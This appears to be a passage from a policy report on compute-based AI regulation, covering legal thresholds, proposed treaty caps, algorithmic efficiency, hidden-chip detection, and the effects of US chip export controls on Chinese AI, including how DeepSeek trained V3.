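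Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude measure of risk, and defend it mainly on practical grounds. Before a training run begins, a developer can use the planned size of the model and its training data to calculate how many operations the run will take. Companies do this anyway, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the weights. A rule based on capabilities cannot do this as easily, because they can't be tested until there is a model.

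Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why it helps to regulate at the training stage. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A rule on training has to cover only the large facilities capable of it, while a rule that applies after training has to cover every machine that could run the model.

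The figure is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, which a developer might lower without making the model much less useful.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many specialised chips, which few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A regulator with access to those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

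### Legal thresholds and proposed caps

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", so its developer takes on the extra duties described earlier. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users, and can change the threshold.

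California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this lower threshold made sense. Specialised biology tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, which means many laboratories could cross the threshold, and there was little evidence on how far extra compute improves such tools.

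None of these laws prohibits training a larger model, but some proposed treaties would. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* give figures for the limit: the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and proposals by Al Ramiah and co-authors, Miotti and co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre.

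| Law or proposal | Duties, licensing or monitoring begin | Training forbidden above |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No cap |
| California and New York | 10^26 | No cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | None given | 10^25 |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The strictest cap is a thousandth of the loosest. The model in the earlier example, which took 6 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal under the Scher draft but too small to trigger the EU's extra duties.

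Miotti and Aguirre would also limit processing speed, which determines how much warning an inspector gets. A developer running at full speed would need almost four months to reach the 10^27 cap under Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second, and more than three years under Miotti's limit of 10^19.

### The same capability for fewer operations

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today, and better methods divide that number by g every year. The time until 10^25 operations are enough is

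t = log 10 / log g years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Until 10^25 is enough | Until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A legislator who picks a threshold therefore cannot tell whether it will stay effective for two years or seven months.

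Cheaper computing adds to the effect. If efficiency triples every year and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year, reaching a tenth of its original level in roughly 19 months.

These averages may not hold for small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models without particular improvements and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Even after adding published estimates for methods they did not test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

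Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, and its advantage grows with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer.

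If this is right, someone with a few hidden chips gains less than the average from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues also think that limits on compute could substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers may not notice what a method can do until they try it on a large run. But "large" here means about 10^22 operations, so a developer just below a cap of 10^24 would already have most of the gains the study describes. The study's coverage also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

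Other researchers interpret the history differently. Ho and colleagues looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale and judged their contribution negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A cap would give developers a reason to look for methods that work at the permitted size.

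Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies re-measure their progress every few months, at whatever scale they are using at the time. If so, little of the gain they report depends on further growth in compute, so a cap at today's scale would preserve most of it. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

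### Leading models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic gave legislators evidence that a limit of 10^26 operations had already become too high. Its chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about pretraining loss, that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that many used considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But a commenter there noted that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

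In 2024, Heim and Koessler described 10^26 as above the frontier, so a threshold there would catch only the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. That generation has now arrived, and much of it seems to fall below the threshold.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending since June that it be lowered to 10^25. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. A lower threshold would not close another gap, the narrow definition of a reportable incident discussed earlier.

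The compute in one training run is also a small part of what a leading company uses. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that would pay for about 140 runs of 10^26 operations. The spending beyond a single run goes to serving customers, running experiments and other uses that a count of one model's operations leaves out.

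Some proposals therefore limit the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, across all its projects. Under the scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company logs every job with its chip-hours, user and model, and auditors check the log. In their example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

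This kind of limit covers small experiments as well as large runs. Like a cap on AI-driven research, it needs a definition of the restricted work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies avoid the limit by relabelling research. The simplest definition they consider counts everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one so that companies can move compute into safety research and services for outsiders.

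### Distillation, longer reasoning and scattered sites

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else has already spent. Take a student model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens written by a teacher with 100 billion parameters. Using the formulas from earlier,

- training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations;
- writing the text takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations.

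The total is about a fortieth of the EU threshold, even including the compute used to generate the teacher's text. Scher and colleagues' draft has a separate cap of 10^23 operations for post-training, so if the student were an existing model, the project's legality could depend on whether that compute counts. A regulator could also count the operations used to train the teacher, but then a university that fine-tunes a small model on a chatbot's answers might need a licence. A cap works better against distillation if it takes effect before anyone has trained a teacher worth copying.

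Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models improved on conventional ones by as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but were much more expensive to run. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations can match a conventional one trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler anticipated similar gains in 2024 and suggested that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for later improvements.

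Repeated attempts have a similar effect where success is easy to recognise. If a model breaks into a computer in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of getting in at least once, with no extra training compute. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of reasoning need large clusters, because inspectors would already be watching those.

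Spreading a run over many sites makes it harder to notice but does not reduce the number of operations, so a threshold or cap still formally applies. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that. At that rate, a single cluster of 16 would need almost five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations.

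A hundred such clusters, costing $50 million in total, could do it in 18 days. If coordinating across sites halved their speed, they would need 36 days. The sites would have to exchange updates. For a model with 50 billion parameters, each update is about 100 gigabytes and takes 13 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Distributed training methods therefore let each site work alone for long periods between exchanges.

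Barnett suggests several countermeasures. One is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would help because, in the simplest methods, each site must hold a complete copy of the model. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Each of these makes the rule more intrusive, and a competent developer could disguise the traffic.

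### Looking for hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips would break down first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. The descriptions below come from that paper. The training times assume, as before, that chips reach 40% of 10^15 operations a second.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
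|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |

A limit of 10^26 is much easier to police than one of 10^24. A developer would need a facility that satellites can probably find to break the higher limit within a year, but could break the lower one in a month inside a building that looks like a hospital's plant room.

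The estimate that satellites can detect data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips rests on one analysis of satellite images. The software used in that analysis recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine images with electricity records and informants. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone is.

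Sales records narrow the search. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million. Chips smuggled past export controls are the hardest to trace this way because they may leave no formal record. If 1% of a million chips were in one secret building, the owner could reach 10^24 operations in three days.

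### Why the Scher treaty also limits research

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Members would gather existing chips into monitored facilities and track new ones. They would pressure countries outside the agreement, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. The restrictions might last for decades.

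The draft also restricts research that makes general AI models more capable or that undermines verification, for example by improving distributed training. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap would fail without them. If training efficiency triples each year, the size of cluster that inspectors have to find falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a permitted cluster of 16 chips could achieve in about six months what now takes 10^24 operations. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

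Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors no time to adjust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that a cap would not restrict it.

A 2025 study by Barnett suggests that much of that research could continue under a cap, although Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a cap would by itself slow it. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, which is half the number the Scher treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can invent a method on a few chips without learning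 how well it works on thousands. Under a low cap, researchers would probably overlook some good ideas and develop others later, but they would still produce a steady supply of modest ones.

Governments would enforce the research limits by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, which could be set out in a list.

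That list of approved methods adds a rule about technique to the compute limit. Such a rule is easier to draft than a ban on reinforcement learning because developers have to show that their method is on the list, so they can't evade the rule by describing a forbidden method in a new way. But it also forbids every harmless new method until somebody approves it.

Barnett's 2026 paper adds an argument for acting early, which is that governments that do not want to restrain AI yet could lose the option of doing so later. It sorts the ways of losing that option by how easily governments could reverse them. They could replace monitoring equipment that someone has learned to fool. It would be difficult to gather up chips that have spread around the world, and almost impossible to make people forget a published algorithm. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips now, at fairly low cost,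 so that they could still enforce a cap later.

Plan A, a proposal described by backslashN, takes the opposite approach to research. It would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is being monitored. If most of Anthropic's recent models needed less than 10^26 operations, that assumption looks weaker, and a secret project could catch up sooner than the plan allows for. How much sooner depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and Anthropic's statement does not include that figure.

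### Objections to a cap

Limits on research interfere with free inquiry more directly than anything in current AI law. A mathematician might break them through theoretical work alone. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they hope to keep the limits narrow outside AI. But nuclear weapons research has few civilian uses, while research on efficient training also helps people build cheaper translation software. A government that keeps lists of researchers and interviews them about their work could also misuse that power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that an unrestrained race could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

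The lost benefits would also be large. Developers could not train a new general model as large as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and was near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing models, though, and the draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Whether the treaty is worth this loss depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a roughly 10% chance of human extinction, which would justify almost any economic loss, but someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand will probably find the treaty absurd.

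Verification is harder between rival countries than within one country. A government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes, and then it cannot prove that it is complying, even if it is. Barnett also notes that limits on research weaken once AI systems can do much of the research themselves, because monitoring human researchers then achieves far less.

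The last objection, known as the overhang argument, is that when a cap ends, society could face years of growth in training compute all at once. Suppose a cap holds training runs at 10^26 operations for five years, while chip factories keep expanding as they would have without it. If the largest runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, as they did before 2024, developers could have enough chips for a run about a thousand times larger on the day the cap ends.

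Gundlach and colleagues' results make the step look riskier because they raise the possibility of methods that do nothing for small runs, or even make them worse, but work very well in large ones. Years of research under a cap could produce several of these methods without anyone noticing, and developers would discover their value all at once.

The thousandfold figure is an upper estimate, because companies barred from training larger models have less reason to buy chips for training. They would still buy chips to serve customers, and a developer could later use those chips for training. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a similar problem, because existing chips would stay in use and a country that withdrew could quickly start a very large training run. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might add a decade of warning, but Scher and colleagues rejected this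 as too costly.

Governments could also raise the cap in stages. If they raised it fourfold each year, the largest runs would grow no faster than they did before the cap, and regulators could test each generation of models before allowing the next. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a temporary cap that ends suddenly, through an election or a collapsed treaty, and weaker against one that governments remove on a schedule. Keeping to a schedule, however, would require governments to keep refusing larger runs to companies with idle chips after the main reason for the cap has supposedly gone.

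### A filter before the tests

Most of these objections do not apply to a threshold used only to select models for closer review. Heim and Koessler compare this to environmental regulation in the United States, where a contaminant above a certain concentration triggers a full risk assessment. Similarly, an EU law on online services requires extra risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Both thresholds are crude, but the important decision depends on the assessment they trigger.

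It is worse for a compute threshold to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model pays for some tests and may then drop precautions that prove unnecessary, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This is a reason to set the threshold low, and Anthropic's figures support a lower one than California and New York chose.

Heim and Koessler also describe reasons to raise a threshold over time. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are safe, and cheaper computing brings smaller developers under the rules. Suppose a regulator starts at 10^25 operations and divides the threshold by three each year to keep up with more efficient training. After two years the threshold would be about 10^24 operations, and a training run of that size cost roughly $700,000 at 2024 prices. Universities and small companies would then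 have to test their models, as the largest developers do.

A law can spare small companies by adding a second condition to the compute limit, such as the number of users, which Heim and Koessler suggest, or the revenue test that California and New York already have. But a small company with few customers can also build a dangerous model, and more will be able to do so as training gets cheaper.

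## What have chip export controls done to the AI that China builds?

The compute caps in the previous section are only proposals, but the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how developers respond to a limit on an input. The experiment has no control group, since nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. The United States also repeatedly changed the rules, usually to close a gap that a chip designer or customer had found.

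### Chips designed to fit the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses performance thresholds to define restricted chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached both of two limits:

- a performance score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on;
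- links to other chips that carry 600 gigabytes per second.

The limit on link speed made sense for large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. It also spared gaming cards, which calculate quickly but have slow links.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100, whose Chinese version is the H800. Engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that the H800's links carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. For AI work, the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100.

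In October 2023, BIS dropped the test on links. A chip now needed a licence if its score reached 4,800, or if its score reached 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 or H800 in China, so it designed the H20.

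| Chip | Performance score | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

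The H20's performance score is just below 2,400, the threshold for a lighter set of controls. The rules no longer counted the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia restored those links to full speed. The rules had never counted memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

That makes the H20 weak for training but strong for inference. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 50 gigabytes. To write one token, the chip has to read all 50 gigabytes from memory, which takes 12.5 milliseconds on the H20 and about 15 on the H100. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. A single user therefore gets 80 tokens per second from the H20 and 67 from the H100. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them but does the arithmetic for each, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster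 for more than about 44 users. (This ignores the memory that each conversation needs.) In training, where arithmetic matters most, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

The 2023 rule therefore left China with a good chip for inference, the H20, shortly before models that reason at length made inference more important. The H20 also suits the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates its attempts, and Chinese companies have used it for ordinary training. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which studies the technology company Tencent, concludes that better training software let Chinese developers produce state-of-the-art models on H20s and other unrestricted chips.

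US controls on chip exports to China have loosened at times as well as tightened. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. During the freeze, Chinese chip makers rushed out their own inference chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, but most people in the industry still thought the H20 gave the best performance for the price. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

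### How DeepSeek trained V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek saved computing power in three main ways.

The largest saving came from sparse experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 divides most of its layers into 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that is always on. A router sends each token to the eight experts that suit it best. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion of them work on any one token, so that is the number to use in the formula for training compute. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, pretraining took

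C ≈ 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Using sparse experts therefore cut the training compute from six times the EU's threshold to a third of it, although a dense model of that size would probably also have been more capable.

Two other figures support the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 in total. Their figure is probably higher because it includes the work that grows with the length of the passage. DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. If the estimate is right, each H800 averaged about 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run.

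DeepSeek also saved computing power by doing most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the data takes up and in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one unusually large value would not spoil the precision of the rest. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

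Sparse experts create a traffic problem, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to travel to the right ones. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation. DeepSeek reduced the waiting in several ways:

- While the chips calculate for one batch of text, they send and receive data for another.
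- Each token may go to at most four machines, because data moves about three times as fast between chips inside a machine as it does between machines.
- A token crosses to another machine only once, and the faster internal links then pass it on to the right chips.
- Twenty of each chip's 132 processing units do nothing but move data.

DeepSeek also trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a common method in which several chips split each multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. That method depends heavily on the chip-to-chip links that Nvidia had slowed down.

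The best-known figure about V3 is its cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The company had many more chips than it used to train V3. The introduction to *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's translated interview with founder Liang Wenfeng, cites an analyst's guess that the company had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

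### Did scarcity make Chinese models efficient?

People often cite V3 to support the claim that export controls made Chinese AI more efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents it as evidence of China's capacity to innovate under constraint. Some of V3's engineering, such as avoiding tensor parallelism, was clearly a response to the controls. Meta, which could buy as many H100s as it could afford, released a dense model with 405 billion parameters in 2024. That model took almost ten times as many operations per token as V3, according to figures in Zhao and colleagues.

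Liang himself seems to believe the claim. According to The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he told investors in 2026 why American developers are worse at cutting costs: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had said, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

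But the main methods did not come from companies under export controls. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, a sparse-expert model, in late 2023, a year before V3. Mixtral used 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). DeepSeek's report cites work on sparse experts going back to 2017, much of it from Google, and earlier research on 8-bit training by Nvidia and others. Nvidia had built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers. DeepSeek's contribution was to make these methods work together at a much larger scale than anyone had reported before.

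Even the code for slow links is only partly a response to the controls. Nvidia cut the speed of the links inside each machine, but the worse bottleneck was the network between machines, which ran at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. That network was standard equipment that American companies also bought, so an American developer that spread its model's experts over many machines would have faced much the same problem.

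A tight budget can explain some of the same choices. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a way for small teams to compete with giants such as Google and Meta, and name Mistral as another company in that position. Liang rejected this explanation for DeepSeek in July 2024, telling an interviewer that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Yet in the same interview he traced one of DeepSeek's most important inventions, a way of compressing the model's working memory, to a young researcher who had studied how earlier designs evolved and wanted to try an alternative. A team then spent months making it work.

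In the same interview, Liang estimated that China's best developers needed twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. This fourfold disadvantage, 21 months after the controls began, is evidence against the idea that scarcity had already made China more efficient.

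A chip shortage can also slow the search for efficiency, as Barnett noted in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the study of 36 innovations described earlier. It gives developers a stronger motive to save computing power but fewer chips for working out how. V3 shows that a talented team with thousands of chips can still find ways to save computing power. A team with only a few dozen chips would have had the same motive but could not have trained the model.

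### What happened after earlier restrictions

Economists have tried to measure how Chinese firms respond to American restrictions, though not in AI. The most carefully designed study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines the restrictions the United States imposed in 2007 on exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and removed 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

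Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%. The affected firms then spent 49% more on research and development and applied for 41% more patents than expected from the comparison. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. When choosing which products to restrict, officials considered how useful each one was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries also sold it. Firms that had lost a product with no other foreign source had more reason to invent a substitute, so the results may exaggerate the effect of a typical restriction. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they matched firms on other characteristics.

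Studies disagree about how the US Entity List has affected innovation by Chinese firms. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that Chinese firms produced fewer and less influential patents after they were added to the list. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, by Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), found that patent applications and research spending rose. The first paper covered about 28,000 firms with a record of patenting, while the second covered companies traded on the Chinese stock market, which may find it easier to pay for more research.

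The World Bank result is a poor guide to DeepSeek. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Limits on chips do not directly end such partnerships, and Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's previous model had come back from abroad.

The World Bank paper and the study of the 2007 rule do agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. This suggests that chip controls would affect invention most clearly at Chinese chip makers, which have gained a protected market, rather than at companies that train models. Patents are an imperfect measure even there, because a firm can patent many substitutes that are worse than what it used to import.

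### Chinese, smuggled and rented chips

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls made China's push for its own chips more urgent and better coordinated. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2019 and that the controls make it harder to achieve. The controls deny China advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and design software. Chinese developers who use weaker chips need more of them, along with more electricity and larger buildings. The two arguments can both be right, since the controls can strengthen China's motive to make its own chips while withholding the tools it needs to make them.

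Export controls have had mixed results so far. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the best Chinese AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's but could close the gap, and that Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly. Blablová and Rahman point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to minutes of an investor meeting, DeepSeek considers a new Huawei system comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. The main constraint is that Huawei cannot make enough of these systems.

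Smuggled chips make up part of the shortfall. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes in *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger companies got. Liang reportedly explained that those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* maintains that the controls impose a large burden on China despite smuggling. That is plausible, since smugglers charge for their risk and cannot easily deliver tens of thousands of matching chips to one building. But outsiders know little about how many chips are smuggled, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) observes that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their AI supercomputers since the controls began.

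Chinese companies could also use the most advanced chips legally by renting them in other countries. The early rules restricted where chips were shipped but did not stop someone in Beijing from logging in to a chip in Malaysia. The Biden administration tried to limit shipments to third countries in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Framework, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before most of it applied. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes an arrangement in which a company called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

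BIS moved against this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main terms:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China and certain other countries.
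- Advanced chips now also need a licence for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but a developer could try to rent through a company it does not formally own. It could also divide its work among several data centres in the hope that each provides less than a "significant" amount. Dividing the work would be difficult for one large pretraining run but much easier for experiments or serving customers. The first rule, in 2022, could be applied using only two numbers from a chip's specification, but four years later enforcement depends on knowing who a data centre's customers really are.

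### The dispute over distillation

A Chinese developer can also benefit from American chips without obtaining any, by paying for access to an American model and distilling it. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

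The two governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong and how much it matters. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to build competitors. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

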